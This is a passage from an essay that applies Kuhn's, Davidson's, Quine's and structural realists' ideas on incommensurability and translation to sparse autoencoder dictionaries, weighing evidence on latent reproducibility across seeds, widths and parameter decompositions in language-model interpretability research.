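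For example, Leask and colleagues report that the "make sure" latent's nearest neighbours in the narrow dictionary have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. If the narrow dictionary's 768 directions are linearly independent, they span the whole 768-dimensional activation space, so some combination of them still equals the "make sure" direction exactly. But that combination might need hundreds of terms, some with negative weights, and an SAE can only add directions in positive amounts. Even in a favourable case, where the latents used are perpendicular to one another and each has a cosine of at most 0.3 with the "make sure" direction, each accounts for at most 9% of that direction's squared length. The combination would then need at least eleven or twelve latents, about a third of the 35 active on an average token.

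This shows that the narrow dictionary has no single word for "make sure", but its code may still carry the information. "Large blue square" had no close match among the simple latents either, yet three of them together reconstructed it perfectly. The narrow dictionary's additional error on "make sure" inputs (a rise of 0.589, against 0.293 for the wider one) is better evidence of a loss. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on the narrow dictionary's code to predict when the "make sure" latent fires. If the classifier succeeds, only the word is missing. If it fails even when it is flexible and has plenty of examples, the code has probably lost the information.

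The network may not use the information that a dictionary loses. Shi and colleagues describe work by Braun and colleagues, who trained SAEs to preserve the model's output as well as some of its later activations. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one direction along which the activations vary a great deal, while the SAE trained to preserve outputs had two. Replacing the activation along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. Most of the 593 latents may well lack counterparts in the other SAE, but losing them would matter little to someone who wants to explain the model's behaviour.

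The information that the latents miss is still in the network. Researchers who build circuits from latents often keep the reconstruction error as an additional node, which holds whatever the latents don't capture. Shi and colleagues report that removing such nodes from the residual stream, the main channel that carries activations from layer to layer, severely disrupted a circuit model built by Marks and colleagues. Some of what the latents miss is therefore important.

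Kuhn allows that people can enrich a vocabulary with foreign terms, but only if the terms are strictly segregated and reserved for special purposes. A historian can use "phlogiston" in a modern sentence as long as readers know that it belongs to an older chemistry. The unmatched GPT-2 latents did not need to be segregated, since adding them to the narrow dictionary improved its reconstruction with all the old latents still in place. This is closer to naming a newly discovered species than to mixing terms from two astronomies. The linked latents do need segregation, and stitching keeps them apart by removing the old group before inserting the new one.

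### Davidson's objection

Donald Davidson attacked the idea of untranslatable conceptual schemes in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argued, roughly, that our evidence that some activity is speech, and expresses beliefs about the world, is also evidence for how to translate it, so we would have no reason to call a wholly untranslatable language a language. He also took Kuhn's success in describing pre-revolutionary science in modern English as evidence against such schemes.

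The objection to total failure of translation also applies to dictionaries. Researchers accept something as a dictionary for a layer only if it reconstructs the layer's activations, and any dictionary that does so supports translation by decoding and re-encoding. Two dictionaries that both pass this test therefore cannot be completely unrelated, so Feyerabend's global version of incommensurability fails here. His premise that observations cannot be reported neutrally also fails, because the activation vector is a list of numbers that exists before anyone trains either dictionary.

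This argument is weaker against Kuhn's local version. He agrees that two vocabularies must overlap in major ways, or else nobody could learn one from the other. Dictionaries of equal width easily meet this condition, with 94% of latents matched in Leask and colleagues' comparison. In their two narrowest dictionaries, latents with closely matched directions also tended to have similar activations. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, similarity of direction and similarity of activation shared 87% of their variance. Melogno (2020) reads Kuhn's distinction between interpretation and translation as a reply to Davidson and to Hilary Putnam, who made a similar objection. On this reading, Kuhn's English account of Aristotle's physics teaches readers some of Aristotle's terms, but doesn't show that English can translate Aristotle.

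Davidson's further argument, about partial failure, was that when a foreign speaker says something that sounds false to us, no evidence can determine whether we should attribute to them a different belief or a different concept. With dictionaries, we often do have such evidence. If a begins-with-S latent stays off for "short", we can check whether the reconstruction still contains the begins-with-S direction. If it does, another latent has taken over the contribution, and the dictionary just divides the material differently. If it doesn't, the dictionary has lost that direction for "short".

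One of Kuhn's metaphors also supports commensurability. He compares speakers who learned the same terms from different examples to people whose maps of the United States use different coordinates. They give different coordinates for Chicago but mean the same city, provided that their maps preserve relative distances. Two dictionaries likewise provide two sets of coordinates for one space, though each distorts distances by its reconstruction error. Kuhn meant the metaphor for members of a single community, so if it fits dictionaries, they are more like two speakers of one language than like Ptolemy and Copernicus.

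### Disagreement about what makes a dictionary good

A common measure of error doesn't settle which dictionary to prefer. Kuhn said that researchers can share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope and still rationally disagree about scientific theories, because they weigh those values differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *methodological* incommensurability, as distinct from taxonomic incommensurability. The corresponding values for dictionaries are sparsity, fidelity and readability.

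Leask and colleagues' figures allow a small test. Suppose we judge their eight GPT-2 dictionaries by the squared error plus a cost $\mu$ for each latent active on an average token. The dictionary of width 49,152 has an error of 1.21 with 42.4 active latents, and the narrowest has an error of 2.72 with 35.2. The narrowest is better overall only if

$$\mu > \frac{2.72 - 1.21}{42.4 - 35.2} \approx 0.21 .$$

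The widest dictionary is best when $\mu$ is below about 0.05, the one of width 49,152 is best over an intermediate range, and a third is best above that range. The other five are not best at any value of $\mu$, so people who disagree about how to weigh sparsity against fidelity still have only three candidates to choose from. Once they agree on $\mu$, they have the kind of algorithm for choosing that Kuhn thought scientists lack.

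Readability reopens the argument because there is no agreed way to measure it. When Leask and colleagues tried to classify texts with a single latent, the effect of dictionary width depended on the dataset. When they tried to remove one concept without disturbing others, wider dictionaries tended to do worse, but not consistently. Shi and colleagues add an example in which even the standard objective seems to favor the wrong dictionary, if latents are supposed to correspond to the sources of the data. For data drawn from two clusters, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two, over a wide range of penalty weights.

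Two researchers can disagree about whether to use the broad base64 latent or the three narrow ones and still translate between them, because they can agree that the broad one is the sum of the narrow ones. Their disagreement matters more for the *direction* of a reduction. Rosaler requires the low-level description to be more accurate, but an SAE trained to preserve outputs can be more accurate about the model's behaviour and less accurate about its activations. So the researchers might reasonably disagree about which dictionary reduces to which.

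### Too many translations, or none

W. V. Quine raised a different difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960). According to Sankey, Quine claimed that two translation manuals can both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible. His invented example is a native word, "gavagai", that people use when a rabbit appears. It could refer to rabbits, to brief stages of rabbits, or to undetached rabbit parts. Pointing can't settle which, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. A linguist who chooses "rabbit part" can compensate elsewhere, for instance by translating the native expression for "is the same as" as "is part of the same animal as". Kuhn thought Quine's arguments support the opposite conclusion equally well, that often there is no translation at all.

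The network with three colours and three shapes can illustrate both. Many translations of "blue" fit the nine combined directions equally well, because shifting every colour by the same amount and every shape by the opposite amount leaves the combined directions unchanged, much as the linguist's two adjustments cancel out. In the other direction, from the six simple latents to the nine combined ones, some scenes with two objects have no translation.

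Trained dictionaries may have the first problem too. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Gerasimov and colleagues retrained SAEs with different seeds to see which latents reappeared. The latents that reappeared carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The others had weak individual effects but were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that such a subspace has several equally good sets of axes and that each run learns one of them. In a plane, for instance, one run might learn the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. The latent along $(1, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.71 with both latents of the second run, so the directions give no reason to prefer either as its translation.

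This is less radical than Quine's thesis. He denied that there are any facts about meaning beyond what speakers' behaviour reveals, whereas a latent's direction and encoder are numbers in a file. Interventions can also distinguish rival definitions that agree on every text. The rotated plane does limit one-to-one bridge laws, but the two pairs of directions span the same space, so a researcher can translate vectors in the plane exactly without deciding which latent corresponds to which.

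### Activations against weights

All of these replies to Kuhn depend on both dictionaries reconstructing the same vectors, but other methods decompose something else. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them, and has developed a method for decomposing the weights instead.

A *parameter decomposition* writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents:

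$$\mathbf{W} = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top} , \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\,(\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}) .$$

Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ the input contains and writes a proportional amount of $\mathbf{u}_c$ to the output. The subcomponents are trained so that only a few matter on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies Goodfire's method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, splitting 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. The model uses an average of about 205 of them at each position in the text.

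| Method | What it has to reproduce | One unit |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | The activation vector at one place | An activation and a direction |
| Transcoder | The output of a sublayer, given its input | A direction to read and a direction to write |
| Parameter decomposition | The weights, and the network's behaviour when only a few units are in use | A matrix that reads one direction and writes another |

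A transcoder and an SAE trained on the same sublayer's output still share a target, so researchers can compare their errors, but the results have been inconsistent. According to Shi and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders as good as SAEs or better on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, while the Gemma Scope release reported that they were strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Differences in tuning may explain the conflict.

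There is also a formal bridge between transcoders and parameter decompositions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be rewritten as a parameter decomposition. Leaving out biases, its output is

$$\sum_c \max(0,\, \mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_c = \sum_c g_c(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}\mathbf{x} ,$$

where the gate $g_c(\mathbf{x})$ is 1 if $\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each transcoder latent thus has the same form as a subcomponent with a gate.

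The shared form doesn't make the units interchangeable. With all gates open, the subcomponents of a parameter decomposition add up to the model's own weight matrix. Opening all the gates of a transcoder gives a linear map that usually corresponds to nothing in the model, because the transcoder imitates a sublayer that has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. This is a little like "mass", a word that Newton's and Einstein's physics share even though they differ on a central law about it, since mass is conserved in Newton's but convertible with energy in Einstein's.

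SAE latents and subcomponents are related in another way. Let $\mathbf{d}_j$ be the direction of a latent before the weight matrix and $\mathbf{e}_k$ the direction of a latent after it. Substituting the sum for $\mathbf{W}$ gives

$$\mathbf{e}_k\cdot\mathbf{W}\mathbf{d}_j = \sum_c (\mathbf{e}_k\cdot\mathbf{u}_c)(\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{d}_j) .$$

The left-hand side is the strength of the connection from latent $j$ to latent $k$, and the right-hand side divides it among the subcomponents. A subcomponent therefore corresponds to a pattern of connections between latents rather than to any latent. That pattern can be hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues report an argument by Olah and colleagues that when feature directions overlap, such connection strengths mix the intended connection with interference. For one feature of a small language model, the intended connection and the interference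 were similar in size, so no threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe their report as low-confidence.

Each decomposition also contains some information that the other lacks. If no text in a collection produces activations along a direction $\mathbf{n}$, adding $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{n}^{\top}$ to the weight matrix changes none of the activations that an SAE is trained on. The SAE would be the same for both networks, but a parameter decomposition would have to account for the difference. The weights alone don't determine which latents fire together, because that also depends on the text. Deriving either description's claims from the other would require additional premises.

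Shi and colleagues summarise a comparison with transcoders from the 2026 work on Goodfire's method. The number of subcomponents in use stayed nearly constant, at about 6,500 to 7,000, across runs that allowed from half to four times the original number. (A table in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lists 9,972 for the main decomposition, so the two counts presumably use different criteria.) The number of transcoder latents in use grew with dictionary size across both widths tested. A one-to-one match between latents and subcomponents could therefore hold at one width at most.

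The developers attribute the stable count to reduced splitting. Their training requires that subcomponents marked as unimportant can be removed in any combination without affecting the output, which penalises units that work only in a narrow context. The trained decomposition only partly meets this requirement. After 320 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the researchers found some that changed the output drastically. A stable count also doesn't show that each run finds the *same* subcomponents. Showing that would require matching them across runs.

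Even without a shared reconstruction target, the methods can be tested against each other on the network's output. Feyerabend thought that experiments could decide between incommensurable theories. His example was Brownian motion, where successful predictions of the random movement of suspended particles supported kinetic theory over thermodynamics, although he denied that either theory could be translated into the other. Researchers could similarly try to remove one ability from a network, once by editing latents and once by editing subcomponents, and measure how much else changes. The result would show which decomposition is better for that purpose. To carry a finding from one decomposition to the other, researchers would still need the connection strengths and evidence about which connections the network uses.

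## Does successful translation show a deeper shared structure?

When findings carry over from one dictionary to another, a natural explanation is that both dictionaries capture something real in the network, since independent training runs are unlikely to produce matching latents by chance. Philosophers have used a similar argument to defend scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, but they have also found a serious weakness in one version of the argument.

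### What two descriptions could share

In 1989 John Worrall looked for something that survives when one successful theory replaces another. His main example was Augustin Fresnel's theory of light from the 1820s, which treated light as a vibration in an elastic ether. Fresnel's equations give the fraction of light that a surface reflects, which is 4% for light that hits glass of refractive index 1.5 head-on. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory implies the same equations without needing an elastic ether. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure, meaning the relations that his equations describe. This position is called structural realism. In 1998 James Ladyman distinguished a modest version, in which structure is all we can know, from a stronger one, in which structure is what fundamentally exists.

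A structural realist about dictionaries could treat individual latents as dispensable, like the ether, and attribute to the network only the relations that translation preserves.

Max Newman raised the main difficulty in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that "some relation has this structure" is true of any collection with enough members, because any list of pairs counts as a relation. Suppose that in dictionary $A$ the latents "blue" and "red" each fire together with "square" but never with each other. We can take three unrelated latents from $B$, for semicolons, French and rugby, and list the pairs semicolons–rugby and French–rugby. This list has the same structure, even though we chose the pairs arbitrarily. The theorem that every network implements every algorithm under unrestricted alignment maps relies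 on much the same freedom.

The usual remedy is to specify the relation in advance. "Fires on the same text as" is not an arbitrary list, and whether three latents in $B$ stand in that relation in the right pattern is a factual question. The angle between two directions and the similarity of two latents' effects on the output are also specific relations. Two dictionaries can match on one of these relations and differ on another, so the claim that they share a structure is incomplete unless it specifies the relation.

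### Churchland, Fodor and Lepore

Philosophers of mind had a similar dispute about how to compare representations in different networks. Paul Churchland proposed that a brain or an artificial network represents a concept as a position in a space with one axis for each unit's activity. On his view, two networks have similar concepts if those concepts occupy similar positions. In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions are comparable only if the axes are the same. If one network's axes stand for hue and brightness and another's for something else, we can't tell from the coordinates (0.2, 0.9) whether the two networks represent the same colour. Churchland would first have to explain what makes two axes represent the same property, which is the kind of question his theory was supposed to answer.

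Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell tested a way around the objection in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They trained small networks to classify colours, varying the input coding and the number of hidden units. For each network they calculated the distance between the activation vectors of every pair of colour samples, then correlated these distances across networks. Suppose a network with two hidden units places red at $(0,0)$, orange at $(3,0)$ and blue at $(0,4)$, and a network with three places them at $(0,0,0)$, $(0,0,6)$ and $(8,0,0)$. The red–orange, red–blue and orange–blue distances are 3, 4 and 5 in the first network and 6, 8 and 10 in the second, so they correlate perfectly even though the two networks' axes are unrelated. Laakso and Cottrell found high correlations between networks with different input codes and different numbers of units. Churchland used their results to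 answer Fodor and Lepore, who remained unpersuaded.

The method avoids Newman's objection because the colour samples fix which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. But all the networks had learned the same categories, and this training alone could have led each network to separate the same colours from one another.

Comparing reconstructions is too easy a test for two dictionaries of one layer. If $A$ reconstructs every vector to within $\varepsilon_A$ and $B$ to within $\varepsilon_B$, then the distance between any two reconstructed vectors differs between the dictionaries by at most $2(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B)$. Accurate dictionaries must therefore give similar distances, because both approximate the same activations. Distances between *codes* are more informative. Given a string of base64 letters and a string of digits, a dictionary with one broad latent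 can assign both the same code, so the distance is 0. A dictionary with separate latents assigns them the codes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are $\sqrt2$ apart. Two dictionaries can therefore preserve the same activation geometry but divide it into latents differently, so evidence of a deeper shared structure has to come from the latents themselves.

### How many latents survive a new seed

The simplest experiment keeps the network, the text and the training settings fixed and changes only the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for several language models. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one, maximising average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine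 similarities were at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. In the Pythia experiments, overlap was lower for wider dictionaries and those with more active latents, and it increased with longer training. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on the sum of activations were more stable than TopK ones, which helps explain why studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries had found overlaps above 90%.

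With nine seeds, about 35% of an average dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, independently of the other runs, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are. Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a latent with a clear description won't necessarily reappear in another run.

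Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured this variation latent by latent in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but few latents were near the average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. With ten times the usual amount of training text, the rarely reappearing group levelled off at around 8% of latents instead of disappearing.

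The researchers then removed latents from the reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of the network. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). Removing the unstable latents still affected both reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned a "substring" more often for unstable latents (39%, against 11% for stable ones) and a "phrase" more often for stable latents (32%, against 4% for unstable ones).

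This gives some support to the idea that translation reveals the network's own structure, since the latents that survive are mostly the important ones. But when Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the most reproducible latents of many runs and trained it briefly, some of its directions drifted towards less reproducible ones. Directions that other runs don't find are evidently also useful for meeting the training objective.

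### A shared subspace without shared latents

The earlier example of two pairs of axes showed that dictionaries can share a plane without matching latent for latent. With three directions in each dictionary, there may be no match at all. For example, dictionary $A$ could have three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and dictionary $B$ could have three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every vector in the plane lies along a direction of $A$ or between two neighbouring ones, and the same is true of $B$, so one or two active latents from either dictionary can reconstruct it exactly. If the network's vectors are spread evenly around the plane, a sparsity penalty favours neither dictionary. Yet the nearest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no latent passes the 0.7 test.

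Translation is nevertheless exact. Adding $A$'s directions at 0° and 120° gives $B$'s direction at 60°, and adding $B$'s directions at 60° and 180° gives $A$'s at 120°. Every latent in either dictionary is thus a composition of two latents in the other, and neither dictionary has the simpler parts. The rule for activations is short too. If $A$'s latents at 0° and 120° fire at $p$ and $q$, then $B$'s latent at 60° fires at the larger of the two values, and one of its neighbours fires at the difference. (The usual one-layer encoder could only approximate these codes.)

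Claims about single latents translate badly, though. Suppose $p$ is larger than $q$, and someone removes $A$'s latent at 0°. In $B$'s terms, the latent at 60° drops from $p$ to $q$, the one at 300° switches off, and the one at 180° switches on at $q$. Removing a single latent in $B$ cannot do this. The dictionaries share the plane, so removing everything in the plane is the same intervention in both.

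To check that training behaves this way, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions and twenty shared a plane. The eighty reappeared in nearly every run, but the other twenty had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

For GPT-2 the evidence is less direct. The directions of the unstable latents have an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they fill, of 59–65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for stable ones. That is still more than 450 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. A random subspace that large would contain more than half of the squared length of a typical random direction, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. But the leading dimensions found in one run describe another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own leading dimensions do, which is stronger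 evidence of shared structure. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent comes from an arbitrary choice of axes.

This is a good case for a structural realist because the subspace is preserved even though the latents are not, much as physicists kept Fresnel's equations after abandoning the ether. It is also disappointing, because "these 450 dimensions matter less than the rest" is much less informative than the description researchers want from a dictionary.

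### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend something much stronger, that there is one privileged set of latents, which good dictionaries gradually uncover. They assume that a representation has the form

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) ,$$

where the columns of the matrix $A$ are directions of length 1 and $z(x)$ lists the strengths of the features, which are never negative. The uniqueness theorem has three main conditions.

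The first is *exact sparsity*: at most $K$ features are active on any input, and together they reproduce the representation without error. The second is *recoverability*. For every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

$$\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for some fixed positive $\gamma$. This guarantees that two different sparse codes never give the same vector, because their difference has at most $2K$ nonzero entries and so can't decode to zero. The last condition is *richness*: every set of $K$ features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary independently enough not to fit into a few lower-dimensional subspaces.

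Given these conditions, suppose another recoverable dictionary also reproduces $f$ exactly. If it has as many latents as $A$ and needs as many active ones, it is $A$ with its latents in a different order. No such dictionary can use fewer active latents, and one with fewer latents in total needs at least twice as many active ones on some inputs.

In the coloured shapes example, a single "blue square" latent could replace "blue" and "square" only because each object had its colour and shape at equal strength. Richness rules out this replacement. If the network can also represent blue at strength 2 and square at strength 1, the resulting vector isn't a multiple of the "blue square" direction, so one latent is no longer enough.

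The plane with three directions fails the recoverability condition. Its directions add up to zero, so the code $(1,1,1)$ decodes to the same vector as $(0,0,0)$. The theorem and the example are therefore compatible, and the dispute is about which of them resembles a real network. With 64 active latents, recoverability requires any 128 directions to be linearly independent. The effective rank of the unstable GPT-2 latents is well above 128, so it doesn't by itself violate the condition, although smaller groups of these latents might.

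Real dictionaries are too small and never reconstruct exactly, so Peng and colleagues prove another theorem that covers dictionaries of width $m$ whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Under some regularity assumptions, such a dictionary recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. Wider dictionaries should then recover more features, starting with the most common, and keep those that narrower ones found.

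They tested this on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072. For Gemini, 72.6% of the latents in the dictionary of width 4,096 had a match in all five wider dictionaries at a cosine of 0.7. For Nemotron, the figure was 69.4%. That is roughly 2,900 latents in each case, many more than the theorem guarantees. If the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers about $\sqrt{m}$ features, or 64 at this width, even when the constant is 1. The result supports the theory's qualitative prediction, but the figure of about 70% could not have been derived from the theory.

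They also trained SAEs of width 16,384 on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of collections. For comparison, they ran principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%. The comparisons aren't equally demanding, because one collection contains the texts of all the others, while some pairs share no data set. But PCA was run on the same data, so similar data can't be the whole reason the SAEs agree.

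The theory's most surprising prediction is that general latents lost to splitting should return in wider dictionaries. In the Gemini dictionaries, a latent for text beginning with "a" covered 96% of cases beginning with "ab" at width 512, 24% at width 2,048, and 95% at width 131,072. The dip disappeared when the narrower dictionaries could use as many active latents as the widest, so splitting may result largely from an overly strict sparsity limit. Loosening the limit could reduce splitting but make dictionaries less reproducible across seeds, as allowing more active latents did for TopK dictionaries in the experiments with Pythia and GPT-2.

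Hierarchies also break the uniqueness result. "Short" never occurs without "begins with S", so richness fails, and for any positive $\lambda$

$$z_{\text{S}}\mathbf{a}_{\text{S}} + z_{\text{short}}\mathbf{a}_{\text{short}} = (z_{\text{S}} + \lambda z_{\text{short}})\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{S}} + z_{\text{short}}\,(\mathbf{a}_{\text{short}} - \lambda\mathbf{a}_{\text{S}}) .$$

Both sides have latents that fire on exactly the same words, but removing the "short" latent subtracts $z_{\text{short}}\mathbf{a}_{\text{short}}$ on the left and a vector that depends on $\lambda$ on the right. The alternatives are therefore equivalent in when each feature is active, as Peng and colleagues say, but not in what removing a feature does.

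### Why the figures differ so much

The lowest agreement comes from physics-informed neural networks, a very different kind of network that learns to solve a differential equation by reducing how much its output violates the equation. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained three of these networks for each of six equations, and three SAEs for each network. Only 1–2% of latents had a match with a cosine above 0.7 in an SAE with another seed.

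| Activations | Width | What varied | Directions compared | Latents matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Seed | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Seed | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Seed | Decoder | 75% on average |
| Two embedding models | 4,096, against five larger widths | Width | Decoder | 69–73% |
| Two embedding models | 16,384 | Text | Decoder | 26–59% |
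| Physics-informed networks | 512 | Seed | Decoder | 1–2% |

Part of the spread could come from differences in how a match is defined. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average of each latent's highest cosine, the fraction of latents whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7, and a stricter test that also requires the encoders to agree. It uses the absolute value of the cosine, so two latents that push the activation vector in opposite directions could count as a match. Requiring a one-to-one pairing makes surprisingly little difference. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same fraction when they took each latent's nearest neighbour, and in GPT-2 the two methods selected nearly identical sets.

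Differences in width and sparsity probably matter more, as does the direction of the comparison. The embedding experiment tested whether the latents of a narrow dictionary also appear in wider ones. Leask and colleagues, who concluded that SAEs find no canonical units, compared in the other direction and found that 43% of a wider dictionary's latents had no counterpart in a narrower one. Both results can hold. If a dictionary doubles in width, keeps every old latent, and adds only latents with no counterpart among the old ones, agreement is 100% by the first test and 50% by the second.

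The physics result isn't a fair test of the atomic theory. The networks' activation vectors have 128 entries, and between 77 and 141 latents were active on an average input. Recoverability would require at least 154 directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 128 dimensions. Codes that dense can write the same vector in many ways, so we should expect different seeds to find different ones.

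Patil and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that the causal role of latents is stable even though the latents aren't. They removed the latent that best tracked a physical quantity, such as the height of a wave, and measured the fraction of the domain that contained 80% of the effect on the output. They report that this fraction has a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the standard deviations in their main results table, which also pool over physical quantities, range from 0.11 to 0.33. Their claim is also about varying the physics network's seed, whereas the 1–2% figure comes from varying the SAE's seed. To show that the causal role is stable when the dictionary changes, one would have to keep the network fixed and compare the effects of removal across its three SAEs.

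Another problem with calling this measure causal is that the SAE reads the last hidden layer, so removing latent $k$ changes the output by $z_k$ times a constant. For the equations with a single output, the map of the effect therefore has the same shape as the map of where the latent fires. A concentrated effect shows only that the latent fires in a small region.

### Other explanations for agreement

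Two SAEs trained on the same layer usually also share their training text and objective, and either could make them agree. So even high agreement between them doesn't establish that the network is the source.

The training objective is an especially troublesome rival explanation because it can make dictionaries agree on a wrong decomposition. If every run on a network that represents colour and shape separately found the nine latents for coloured shapes, reproducibility would be perfect, but every dictionary would misdescribe the network. The GPT-2 experiments provide slight evidence of a trade-off between reproducibility and accuracy. An SAE trained with a penalty on the sum of activations, which favours such combined latents, had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but explained only 83% of the variance in the activations. The TopK dictionary with a similar number of active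 latents had 52% stable latents and explained 89% of the variance. Lower accuracy doesn't prove that a decomposition is wrong, but it is a reason not to rank training methods by reproducibility alone.

A control with random weights distinguishes between some of these explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on an untrained GPT-2, and the fraction of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of cosine thresholds. The text, architecture and SAE objective were the same, so they can't produce the agreement without something the network learned. This is stronger evidence than readable descriptions, since the random network's latents could still score highly on automatic interpretation. However, the control doesn't show that stable latents are the network's units. A trained network's activations may have more pronounced clusters and directions, which the SAE objective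 could divide in a reproducible but misleading way.

Training dictionaries on different text collections tests another explanation, that latents reflect patterns in the text. For example, a latent that appears only in dictionaries trained on Wikipedia may reflect how often topics occur together there. In the embedding models, up to 59% of latents match across text collections, which counts against this explanation for those latents. A failure to match is ambiguous, because a small dictionary may leave out a rare feature that is present in the network.

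Tests of translation also need to control for the random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, and they suspect that another group's success in matching these SAEs across adjacent layers depended on it. When two dictionaries start with the same random directions, a match between them is little independent evidence of a deeper shared structure.

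When different networks agree, it is harder to rule out their training data as the explanation. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did, though joint training encourages such agreement. Peng and colleagues go further and conjecture that different models draw on a common stock of "platonic atoms". But language models learn from text that people wrote about things they care about, at the scale at which they live. The models could all acquire a feature for dogs because dogs are common in that text, even if there are other sensible ways to divide up the world. A network trained only on protein structures might need quite different features. This matters less for two dictionaries of the *same* network, because a feature that the network learned from human habits is still a real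 feature of the network.

### One decomposition or several

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is correct. A single activity at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below, in this case the opening and closing of ion channels. On their view, feature splitting seems like a failure only if one expects a unique decomposition. They argue that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes may favour different decompositions. Paulo and Belrose draw a similar conclusion from their experiments, calling a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition"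 of activation space.

The comparison with biology works well for base64. The broad latent and the three narrow ones are plausibly different levels of detail, and a researcher can move between them as a physiologist moves between neurons and channels. The comparison works less well for the rotated directions in a plane. Those dictionaries have the same level of detail and cut across each other, and changing the seed doesn't change a dictionary's purpose. Williams and colleagues allow for cross-cutting models because each model serves a different explanatory aim. If two dictionaries serve the same aims equally well, their differences look more like a choice of coordinates than two perspectives worth keeping.

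If its conditions held, the uniqueness theorem would refute the claim that nothing in the network favours one decomposition over another. It would not refute pluralism. A pluralist can accept the result, much as a chemist who accepts atoms can still talk about acids. The theorem singles out one dictionary among those that describe the representation exactly and sparsely, but someone who wants to monitor a network for encoded text may be better off with a broad latent that isn't atomic.

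### What a common base would reduce

Suppose that atomic features exist, and that two dictionaries $A$ and $B$ both describe mixtures of them. Write $\mathbf{z}$ for the list of atomic strengths on an input, and suppose the dictionaries' codes are

$$\mathbf{a} = g_A(\mathbf{z}) , \qquad \mathbf{b} = g_B(\mathbf{z}) .$$

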